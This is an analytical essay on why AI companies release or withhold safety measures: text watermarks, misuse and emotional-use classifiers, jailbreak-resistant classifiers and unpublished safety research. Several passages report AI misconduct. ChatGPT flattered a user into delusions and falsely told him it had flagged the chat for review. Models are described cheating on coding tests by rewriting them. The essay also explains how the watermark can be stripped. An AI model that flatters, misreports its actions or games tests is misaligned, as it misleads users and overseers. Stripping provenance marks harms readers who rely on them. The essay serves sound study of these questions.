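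The question therefore included the condition about a rival, at least as the Journal reported it. (OpenAI has not published the questionnaire.) Readers could easily miss the condition because the article's opening, which OODA Loop excerpted, said only that the technology would turn off nearly a third of loyal users. The Decoder repeated the short version. BGR gave the full condition, but earlier in its article it claimed that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, which is a much stronger threat than using it less.

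The explanation that competition kept OpenAI from releasing the watermark assumes that people would leave only because they could switch to an unmarked alternative. If so, OpenAI could have released it safely as long as its rivals did the same. The finding that nearly 30% would cut back is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. Testing it would also require asking how many people would cut back if every chatbot carried a watermark. If the answer were 28%, the rivals' behaviour would hardly matter, because users would simply dislike the watermark. If it were 5%, most of the loss would come from moving first. If OpenAI asked that question, the result isn't public.

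Aaronson's account gives the explanation some independent support. He told Axios in January 2025 that "every company is leery of doing this unilaterally" because each fears losing some customers to competitors. But he had worked at only one of these companies, so he is a better source on OpenAI than on the others.

### Would the users really have left?

Threatening to leave is easier than leaving, which means giving up saved conversations and learning to use another product. The question, at least in the form that became public, also didn't measure how much less people would use ChatGPT. If nearly 30% of users each cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by about 3%, assuming they were otherwise typical. If half of those users left for good, it would fall by about 15%. A company might accept a 3% loss for the sake of its reputation but refuse a 15% loss.

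The survey could also have understated the loss. A student who relies on ChatGPT to cheat has good reason not to hint at it to OpenAI. Respondents also had to imagine being caught, which probably felt remote in April 2023, when few people had heard of text watermarks.

How people would have reacted to the watermark depends heavily on who got the detector. Readers can't see the watermark, so most customers would have noticed it only through its consequences, such as a teacher's email or a news story about someone losing a job. If OpenAI had given the detector only to a dozen research groups, a typical office worker might never have encountered either. Both would have been more likely if OpenAI had put the detector on a web page open to every teacher. The published account doesn't indicate that the survey distinguished between these cases.

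It is also unclear why users objected. Infosecurity Magazine attributed their objections mainly to the watermark's ability to catch cheating and plagiarism, but the Journal's passage about the survey gives no motive. Since 69% expected false accusations, many honest users may have been nervous too.

OpenAI could have got much better evidence than the survey by announcing the watermark in one country and comparing ChatGPT use there with use elsewhere. No such trial before 2026 is publicly known. But even an inaccurate survey could affect the decision, because if managers believed that a large share of users would switch to competitors, they had a reason to wait.

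### Were OpenAI's public reasons good ones?

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Journal that the watermark was "technically promising" but had important risks, which the company was weighing while it researched alternatives. Thurrott's *OpenAI Built Text Watermarking Solution to Detect AI-Generated Content* quoted the spokesperson defending a "deliberate approach", given the tool's likely effect on "the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". On Sunday 4 August 2024, after the Journal's story ran, OpenAI added a longer explanation to a blog post from May. It confirmed that the watermark existed and gave the reasons below, which did not include fear of losing users.

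**People could remove the watermark easily.** OpenAI said a user could translate the text, have another model rewrite it, or ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. The last method would work against a scheme like Aaronson's because the secret number for each word depends on the few tokens before it. ChatGPT would choose each word with the special character in front of it, but the detector would check the text without the characters, so it would calculate different numbers and find no pattern.

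Still, OpenAI marked its pictures even though the marks were easy to remove. In the same blog post, OpenAI conceded that people could remove the C2PA information from an image, but called it an important resource for building trust. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Advancing content provenance* that a screenshot or a change of file format can destroy it.

Commenters on Daily Nous disagreed about whether a beatable detector was worth having. Nate Sharadin thought that detectors were useless if any capable model could paraphrase the text. Another commenter, who had taught for 15 years, compared the watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers even though the police can't stop everyone determined to speed. The teacher has the better argument about cheating, because most of the benefit would come from students who don't bother with workarounds, but Sharadin's objection is much stronger for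 propaganda.

OpenAI's new text watermark was still easy to remove in October 2026. Rijo reported that detection in OpenAI's tests fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, also noted that editing could weaken the mark. OpenAI went ahead in the EU without having fixed this weakness, so the weakness cannot have made release impossible in 2024.

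**The watermark could stigmatise people who write in a second language.** OpenAI said its research suggested a disproportionate effect on some groups, such as non-native English speakers, but it published no figures. It was describing harm from correct results, unlike the false positives that style-based detectors give for non-native writers. A Polish engineer who has ChatGPT tidy up a report in English has done nothing wrong, but a manager who sees a positive result may think less of the work.

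That risk seems real, and it extends beyond language. One Daily Nous commenter, Simon, imagined a government report at least as good as any other that officials would reject if they knew AI had helped write it. Others replied that readers who care how a report was written are entitled to know, and that a business has no right to mislead them because the truth would lower the price it can charge. The disagreement is partly about whether the readers' prejudice is reasonable, which a watermark can't settle.

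The potential harm to non-native English writers is a better argument against a public detector than against marking text. OpenAI could have limited the detector to people who agreed not to use it on individuals, and its staff had already discussed limited access. In 2026 the company did something similar, marking text but restricting the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. It began in the EU, where few people speak English as a first language. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider the harm to non-native writers overwhelming, though the law left it little choice of region.

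**Even a low error rate would produce many false accusations.** This is true, and it is the most serious of the public reasons, because a student can't easily undo the damage if a university wrongly punishes them. OpenAI did not publish the watermark's false positive rate. But in 2023 it had let anyone use a classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts in OpenAI's own test. If the watermark's detector had wrongly flagged 1%, it would have produced one-ninth as many false accusations as the classifier on the same number of honest essays. Withholding the watermark also didn't protect students from other detectors, since teachers could still use commercial services that judge style and have their own errors.

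As with stigma, this harm comes from the use of the detector, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI left the text unmarked. However, text marked today stays marked, and a detector released five years later could expose it, so a user might reasonably object to the marking even if nobody has the detector yet.

OpenAI's preferred alternative in 2024 was metadata, meaning signed information attached to a text, which it said would give no false positives. But a student who copies a few paragraphs into an essay usually leaves the metadata behind. OpenAI admitted that it was too early to judge how well metadata would work. In 2022, Aaronson had considered having the company store everything GPT wrote and search the archive when someone asked about a text. He thought this might be necessary for some police investigations, but worried that the answers could reveal how other people had been using GPT.

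The risk of false positives remained in October 2026, and OpenAI cited it again when it kept the new detector off the public web.

**OpenAI worked on images, audio and video first.** It said that people widely considered these riskier than text. By May 2024 it had added content credentials to its images and a watermark to its experimental voice model, and it was inviting outside researchers to apply to test an image detector. A small team has to choose what to work on first, and a faked recording of a politician can do more damage in a day than a faked essay.

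Priorities of this kind explain why a company has not built a tool, but they are a much less convincing reason for not using one it has already built. One of the Journal's sources said that releasing the watermark was a matter of pressing a button. This was probably too simple, since somebody would have had to run the detector, decide who could use it and deal with complaints from people it had flagged, but that is far less work than inventing a watermark. By October 2026 those priorities no longer applied anyway, because OpenAI had already released public tools for identifying its images and audio. It then announced marking for text in response to the EU's law, and limited it to the EU in ChatGPT.

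### How much did the fear of losing users count?

Together, OpenAI's public reasons make a reasonable case for keeping the detector from the general public. They make a weak case for leaving all ChatGPT text unmarked and for denying the detector even to a few universities that would have tested it. A desire to keep users would explain both decisions, which is some indirect evidence that it mattered. But a cautious company might have done the same after a recent failure, particularly if it expected newspapers to blame it for every student the detector wrongly accused.

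The direct evidence comes from the documents and from Aaronson. OpenAI asked its users whether a watermark would drive them to a rival, and the Journal described employees as torn between transparency and keeping those users. Aaronson says the company worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competing model. He wrote this after leaving OpenAI's staff, and he was disappointed as the watermark's inventor, but his account agrees with the documents, and he doesn't claim money was the only reason.

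Events in 2026 complicate the commercial explanation. The survey had asked about a rival without a watermark, but by the time OpenAI acted, Google was marking Gemini's text and Anthropic had begun marking Claude's worldwide, as The Next Web reported in August. If OpenAI had been waiting only for its main competitors, it could then have marked ChatGPT's text everywhere, but it left the text unmarked outside Europe. It may have had other doubts, worried about the many smaller models whose text carries no mark, or seen an advantage in offering unmarked text when its main competitors did not.

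A record of the June 2024 discussion would probably reveal more than any of this, but OpenAI has not published one. Outsiders know that the company measured the risk of losing users and that its staff argued over it, but not whether OpenAI would have released the watermark if 3% of users, rather than nearly 30%, had said they would use ChatGPT less.

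## Which misuse classifiers are shared, and which are left unused?

A misuse classifier reads prompts or replies and flags harmful ones. Users can't see a text watermark, but they notice at once when a chatbot refuses a request, so a classifier can annoy customers every day, including those who meant no harm. How often it does so depends largely on the threshold for flagging a message.

### From a score to an action

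The classifier gives each conversation a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, the chatbot might refuse to answer or show a warning, or the system might pass the conversation to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent people, because harmless conversations can look suspicious, such as when a crime novelist or a nurse asks about poisons.

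The numbers below are invented. They describe a chatbot that has a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and stops any that score above the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful conversations caught | Innocent conversations interrupted | Extra interruptions per extra harmful conversation caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 500 | – |
| 0.7 | 800 | 5,000 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 30,000 | 167 |

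Someone who has ten innocent conversations a week would be interrupted about once every four years at the highest threshold, every five months at the middle one, and every three weeks at the lowest. Catching the last 150 harmful conversations requires by far the most interruptions of innocent ones. Whether that is justified depends on what would have happened in those harmful conversations, and the people who would have been hurt are often not the company's customers.

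Developers sometimes decide first how often a classifier may interrupt conversations, then accept whatever protection it provides at that rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, before testing how well each one resisted attack.

A better system can block fewer harmless requests without giving up much protection. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen toxic and harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. These were refusals by the models, not scores from a separate classifier, but the trade-off is the same. A company that finds its classifier too intrusive can therefore pay for a better one or, more cheaply, raise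 the threshold.

### The emotional-use classifiers

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published 25 classifiers that detect emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. Each is a written instruction to a language model (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). One has the model check whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" and output yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers, for signs such as loneliness and dependence, run first. The other 20 detect more specific behaviour, and each runs only if a related broad one gives a positive result. The researchers made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. They also put the instructions online, along with those for a later, larger set.

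Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's published classifiers on ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Over 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). The classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness" (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

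Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, strengthened safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions. It did not say whether it had been running the classifiers on live conversations. Adler had left OpenAI before the chats became public, so he inferred the disconnection from what happened to Brooks. Landymore wrote that OpenAI seemingly wasn't using the classifiers, or at least hadn't said that it was.

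The flag rates are striking, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the "unwavering agreement" classifier also flagged half of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary chats about recipes, 85% would mean much less. Phang and colleagues found that some of their classifiers activated far more often than others. They had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they warned that the results were descriptive statistics about patterns of use, not precise measurements of individual conversations.

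In the original study, a single flagged message could be enough to mark a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged 30% of ordinary messages, and its errors were independent, it would mark 97% of harmless ten-message conversations. This is a good reason not to cut someone off after one flagged message. But OpenAI could have used a stricter rule, such as having a person review a very long chat when a classifier flags most of the replies. Brooks's conversation would have stood out under almost any such rule.

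Even a good rule would produce many false alarms, because the condition is rare. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. If a classifier caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of everyone else, it would flag about 450,000 people correctly and 4 million wrongly. Locking all of them out would be absurd, but a suggestion to take a break would take up only a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time. A company can therefore set a lower threshold for milder actions.

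It is also uncertain whether the usual actions help. Stanford University researchers who studied delusional conversations concluded that automated tools could flag worrying patterns, but that giving people a crisis line number may not be effective. Many of their participants had gone through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot.

Brooks also repeatedly reported the problem to OpenAI's support staff, who sent largely generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. So a classifier would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had been ready to act on its flags. By the end Brooks was asking for an interruption, so he is an odd example of a user whom one would have driven away.

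OpenAI then worked on the model itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. Improving the model may be preferable to using a classifier because it doesn't interrupt users. But OpenAI couldn't have calculated that reduction without some way of grading replies, so by then it had tools for detecting bad ones, which may or may not have been the tools it had published.

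### Lost visits and lost revenue at Facebook and Meta

Outsiders know much more about a similar decision at Facebook. In 2020 the company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to get the bad rating. Staff trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would rate as bad and to show them lower in the news feed. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the algorithm made objectionable posts less visible but also reduced "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook.

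An internal summary called the results good except for the drop in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". In the next experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More of the objectionable material stayed in people's feeds, sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved that version.

This is stronger evidence of a commercial motive than anything public about the emotional-use classifiers, because the staff who made the change wrote down their reasons. A Facebook spokesman told the newspaper that the company never changed the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That is compatible with the summary, since a drop in use can be the deciding reason without being the only one.

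Facebook also limited its use of a classifier for "hate bait", posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. It used the classifier in groups but not on pages. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team had found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied that politics or lost usage had stopped the project. He reasonably objected that the classifier could punish publishers for other people's comments, and that attackers could bury a page by posting abuse on it.

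Meta, Facebook's parent company, has systems that estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters that, according to internal documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when the estimate reached 95%. (The article is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page for *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.) If the estimates were accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds were frauds, and all 100 could continue to advertise. Meta charged such advertisers higher prices instead of banning them, so it sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one.

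In the first half of 2025, according to the same documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge noted that this limit covered both scam ads and honest ads blocked by mistake. Blocking a scam ad therefore counted as much toward the limit as blocking an honest ad of the same value, so even a perfect classifier would soon reach it.

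Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that the higher prices had reduced scam reports and, slightly, advertising revenue. Meta's system classifies advertisers, not chatbot conversations, but it shows how a company can use a working classifier every day and still choose a threshold that lets most suspect advertisers continue.

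### Classifiers that companies give away

In October 2025 OpenAI released two safety classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, for anyone to download, modify and use. Most classifiers learn one set of rules from thousands of labelled examples and have to be retrained when the rules change. These two instead judge content against a written policy that the developer supplies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find reviews that look fake.

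OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, though both beat GPT-5's reasoning model, which is much larger. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. It released the models despite these limits, as a "research preview", but was still withholding its text watermark, partly on the grounds that it was technically weak.

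Google and Meta had already made similar releases. In 2024, Google published ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers for harmful text. In March 2025, it added ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier for researchers and developers (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, *Safer and Multimodal*, 2025). The following month, Meta released new protection tools for developers building with its Llama models (Meta, *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy*, 2025).

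These releases have a commercial use, because businesses are more likely to build chatbots on a company's models if they can easily control what the chatbots say. Anthropic had been winning business customers partly because of its reputation for strong safeguards. *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some observers thought OpenAI wanted to reduce that advantage. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models and OpenAI had 25%.

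Publishing a classifier also carries a safety risk. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that open classifiers help attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can privately study a copy and look for ways around it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied, in effect, that determined attackers succeed anyway, so developers might as well have something that stops the others. OpenAI evidently accepted the risk. That makes the risk a weaker excuse for withholding other classifiers of this general kind, though it could still justify keeping secret those that guard against weapons.

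A company that gives away a classifier doesn't have to choose the threshold for blocking content. A gaming forum that uses OpenAI's classifier sets its own threshold, and if it blocks too many innocent posts, its own members complain and OpenAI loses no ChatGPT users. Facebook's algorithm and Meta's fraud system, however, affected the company's own visits and revenue. That difference explains most of these cases better than the quality of the tools does.

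OpenAI's emotional-use classifiers count as withheld only if publishing them and using them are separate decisions. OpenAI published them, and Adler could run them from outside the company, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI used them to affect live conversations. Publishing them did not interrupt any user's conversation, though it may have embarrassed the company later.

### Classifiers that companies run at a cost

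Anthropic runs classifiers that guard Claude against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though they can interrupt the company's own users. Their main purpose is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. An early prototype resisted more than 3,000 hours of attempts, but it refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledged that such a system "might be safer, but also might not be practical to deploy".

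The improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals was not statistically significant, at about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, but the same rate would produce 3,800 in a million conversations. Anthropic put classifiers of this kind into service with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026). But Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, later wrote that drawbacks like these had limited the system's viability.

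Anthropic then found a way to lower the threshold without refusing more people. In the newer design, a check that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and makes the decision. One version sent about 10% of traffic to the second check. Users don't notice that check, whereas refusing a tenth of all conversations would ruin the product. The latest version reduces the compute needed for the first check by reusing calculations that Claude already performs when it writes an answer.

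Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system needs about 1% more computation and has a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, or 500 in a million. The refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe that test as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real conversations without acting on them, so it probably didn't block any users' queries. Still, the fall from 3,800 to 500 shows that a high refusal rate on harmless queries can be a temporary reason to withhold a classifier, if somebody is working to reduce it.

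OpenAI also devotes substantial resources to screening. It based the classifiers it gave away on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI reported that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. To save time, it uses small classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner should examine, and sometimes runs the check in the background while the user reads the answer. More recently, OpenAI began monitoring Astra, one of its most capable models, for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers have it use tools. *Exstill* reports that this monitoring takes significant computing power.

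So companies do interrupt their own users and spend money to do it. The weapons classifiers suggest they will when it lets them sell a model they would otherwise have to hold back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, allows it to release models with dangerous abilities only if its safeguards, such as classifiers, reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A classifier for flattery doesn't make a release possible in this way, and neither does a text watermark, at least where no law requires one.

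The type of harm probably matters as well. A chatbot that helped someone build a weapon would be a disaster for its maker, and few customers ask questions close to that subject. Excessive agreement, by contrast, is something people often enjoy. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. A classifier for these emotional conversations would interrupt some of the product's most devoted users.

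OpenAI does, however, screen emotional conversations for self-harm, using small classifiers and Safety Reasoner. The danger there is easier to recognise, and the company would face obvious blame. Brooks's conversation contained months' worth of flattery about mathematics in a few weeks. No single message needed to look dangerous, so a system built to catch dangerous messages could miss it. This partly technical explanation for the gap may be as important as the commercial one.

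### The image detector

OpenAI's image detector also moved from restricted access to public use, but by a different route. It is a provenance tool, but the May 2024 version worked like a misuse classifier, estimating from the image alone the likelihood that DALL·E 3 had made it. OpenAI gave access only to approved testers, although in internal tests the detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of non-AI images.

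Even with figures that good, a newspaper that checked 10,000 genuine photographs could get up to 50 false alarms. The detector also mistook some rival models' images for DALL·E 3's, which was a bigger problem. OpenAI found that cropping and compression had little effect on accuracy, but some other changes reduced it. A public tool with these weaknesses would have helped many people but misled some.

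In May 2026 OpenAI opened a web page where anyone could check an image. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the page builds on lessons from the 2024 detector, but it looks for content credentials and the SynthID watermark instead of guessing from a picture's appearance. If it finds neither, it draws no conclusion, because someone may have removed them. In July OpenAI added audio and a way for other organisations to build the check into their own software, and the tool now accepts PDFs too (OpenAI).

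The two-year wait therefore has a plausible technical explanation, since OpenAI released a public detector once it had a more dependable method. But OpenAI also seems to have grown more cautious, since in 2023 it offered everyone a text classifier that was far less accurate than this image detector. Fear of losing customers is a less likely reason, because OpenAI was already attaching content credentials that anyone could read to the same images.

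## Why do evaluation methods and safety findings stay inside companies?

Users notice a classifier when it blocks a request, but they see no sign of a test that the company runs only on its own models. Outsiders may not know what the test covered, how the model did, or even that the test exists.

Safety hoarding is one possible reason companies keep evaluation methods and safety findings private. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which uses the term, expresses confidence that the leading companies keep some safety research to themselves, but much less certainty about why.

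### Reasons to hoard

Suppose a company finds a training method that halves how often its model cheats on programming tasks, for instance by rewriting a test so that broken code passes. Business customers will pay for a model that cheats less. The company can advertise the improvement without explaining it, but it loses its advantage once a rival learns the method.

The method would be worth even more if a government began to demand proof that models rarely cheat, because the company could comply at once while its competitors spent months catching up. The essayist suggests that a company might also save a finding until the public cares more about AI safety, when it would earn more praise. Waiting has drawbacks, since reputations take years to build and rivals may make the same discovery in the meantime. The essayist still leans slightly towards waiting, because research gets more attention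 once people care about the subject. But waiting seems unwise in a field where results often go out of date within a year.

Other findings are a liability from the start. These include safeguards that cost too much to run and problems without a solution. For example, a team might find that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who spell badly, and not know how to fix it. Publishing this would bring newspaper stories and questions from hospitals, and the company would have no good answer to either. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essayist that publishing a problem there was "much harder" without a solution.

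A company protecting a selling point would publish its good scores and hide its methods. If it instead feared embarrassment, it would hide its bad scores but might willingly publish a method that works.

In both cases, much of the harm falls on other people. A rival may release a model that the hidden method would have made safer. Outside researchers may repeat work that a company has already done, or neglect a problem because they wrongly assume the companies are handling it. But the essayist sees one possible benefit in withholding, because a company that cannot borrow safety research has to employ its own safety team, which will probably understand the safeguards better.

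### What current and former staff report

People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of how freely they could publish research. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published", where "x-risk" means risks to humanity's survival. He also said that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who later ran OpenAI's classifiers on Allan Brooks's conversation, said he met resistance on a few projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former member of Superalignment, a safety team that OpenAI has since disbanded, recalled that the team was mostly free to publish. The former policy researcher said that getting approval had become harder over the past few years.

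All of these people may be right, because they worked on different subjects at different times. A technical paper about training is less likely to alarm a communications department than a policy paper about an unsolved danger.

The two accounts from Anthropic are more favourable. In late 2023, a prominent staff member told the essayist that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt its business, though it didn't publish everything. More recently, a lead researcher said that people were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were describing their own employer, so they may have been generous.

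The most specific evidence concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the company had tightened its review of research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today, meaning the Google research on which current language models are built.

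This is good evidence of commercial secrecy but weaker evidence that companies withhold safety research. The embargo covers generative AI in general, so many of the delayed papers are presumably about making models more capable. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse, which fits the fear of embarrassment. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have published quickly. It may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to give OpenAI time to fix the faults, as security researchers normally do.

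An unpublished finding may also have reached other companies privately, through friends or through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Nobody has measured how much safety research stays unpublished. The essayist proposes tracking the share of each company's papers that are about safety. A fall in that share would be some evidence of withholding, although cuts to safety staff could also explain it.

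### Crash data as a trade secret

More systematic evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations in 2023 for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025). All of them worked with autonomous driving data, including records of crashes and near-crashes.

All the participants agreed that sharing such records would be useful, but most were unwilling to make them public. One research scientist complained that a huge number of autonomous cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area and "just collect the same data over and over".

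Participants worried about what a rival could work out from the data. If a company labels every video in which someone is lying on the road, a competitor learns that this is a useful sign of a collision with a cyclist. Other records reveal sensors on unreleased prototypes or situations in which the software fails, and some raise questions about who was legally to blame. The records are also expensive to prepare. One participant described a team of 600 to 700 people who labelled data. Another called the data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market.

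Participants did not regard privacy as a key obstacle, though earlier research discusses it more than any other. Most already blurred faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be only an "excuse" for not sharing. If so, it gave these companies a respectable public reason for secrecy, even though their own staff thought the privacy problem could be overcome.

Like a set of labelled crashes, a set of prompts on which a chatbot fails takes a lot of work to assemble, shows where the product is weak, and could help a competitor train its own. So AI companies probably feel some of the same reluctance to share it.

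The comparison has limits. The researchers found their participants through personal contacts, and nearly all of them had a Western perspective. People who agree to such an interview may also be more open than their colleagues. The essayist also points out that self-driving companies can't put their cars on the road until they show that they are safe, whereas developers of language models have faced no such test. Companies therefore need safety knowledge to sell self-driving cars. If governments imposed a similar test on chatbots, AI companies would have more reason to develop safety techniques, but also more reason to keep them secret.

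Car makers sometimes share safety technology with their competitors. Volvo, for example, gave up its patent rights to the modern seat belt so that other car makers could fit it too.

### Effort, spoiled tests and danger

Small improvements are especially likely to go unpublished because teams lack the time to write them up. Suppose a team makes a test more reliable by rewording its confusing questions. The change is useful but not novel enough for most journals, and a publishable account would take weeks of checking, editing and internal approval. Meanwhile, the team has to test the next model. Many such improvements could add up to a lot of unpublished knowledge without anyone deciding to hide it.

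As one remedy, the essayist suggests publishing short, informal research notes. Trying this would also help show what the main obstacle is. A company that accepts rough notes should publish far more if the obstacle is the effort of writing, but little more if it is commercial caution.

Publishing a test can also ruin it. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the dangerous requests in a test it has never seen. Its developer publishes the test, copies spread across the web, and the next model trains on half of the questions along with the correct refusals. If the new model memorises those answers but is otherwise no safer, it will score 90%, because it will get all of the familiar half right and 80% of the rest. Its failure rate will appear to have halved, but it will still comply with 20% of dangerous requests it hasn't seen.

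That is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but not to withhold the model's score or refuse to explain how the test works with a few sample questions. A company can also share the full test with an outside group that agrees not to publish it.

The essayist describes a stranger kind of contamination, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A model trained on many accounts of AI systems misbehaving may become more likely to misbehave itself. One response would be to publish less about misbehaviour, but Turner doesn't want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of other training tokens.

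Some research is dangerous to publish because it improves models' abilities along with their safety. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers intended it to make models do what people want, but it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell, and the profits paid for more powerful models. A company that kept the next such technique secret might be slowing a dangerous race, but it would also be keeping a profitable technique for itself, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting for safety or profit. That would make it hard to enforce any law requiring companies to publish their safety research.

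### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had limited access to the findings because of the danger and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

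The companies did publish what defenders most need to know. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer family of cryptography based on different mathematics, and the companies supported the US government's call to switch to those standards sooner. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

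Danger is a convincing explanation for keeping this method secret. A bank that needs a year to replace its encryption would gain almost nothing from seeing the method, while an attacker could use it throughout that year. A commercial motive is hard to find, since a detailed account would be excellent advertising for the models' mathematical ability.

Still, secrecy can only give organisations more time to switch. If two companies made such discoveries separately, a third may well too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from finding similar weaknesses. The case for withholding the method therefore weakens as more organisations switch. The reason for keeping the dates secret is also less clear. Publishing them might help an attacker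 guess which models can do the work, but it would also show how long the companies waited before telling the public.

The two companies issued a warning without disclosing the attack. A developer can usually do the same with an evaluation by reporting how often its model failed while withholding the prompts that made it fail.

### Why silence ought to look suspicious

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to publish even mediocre scores. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sensible buyers will treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality, which can push almost every seller to disclose.

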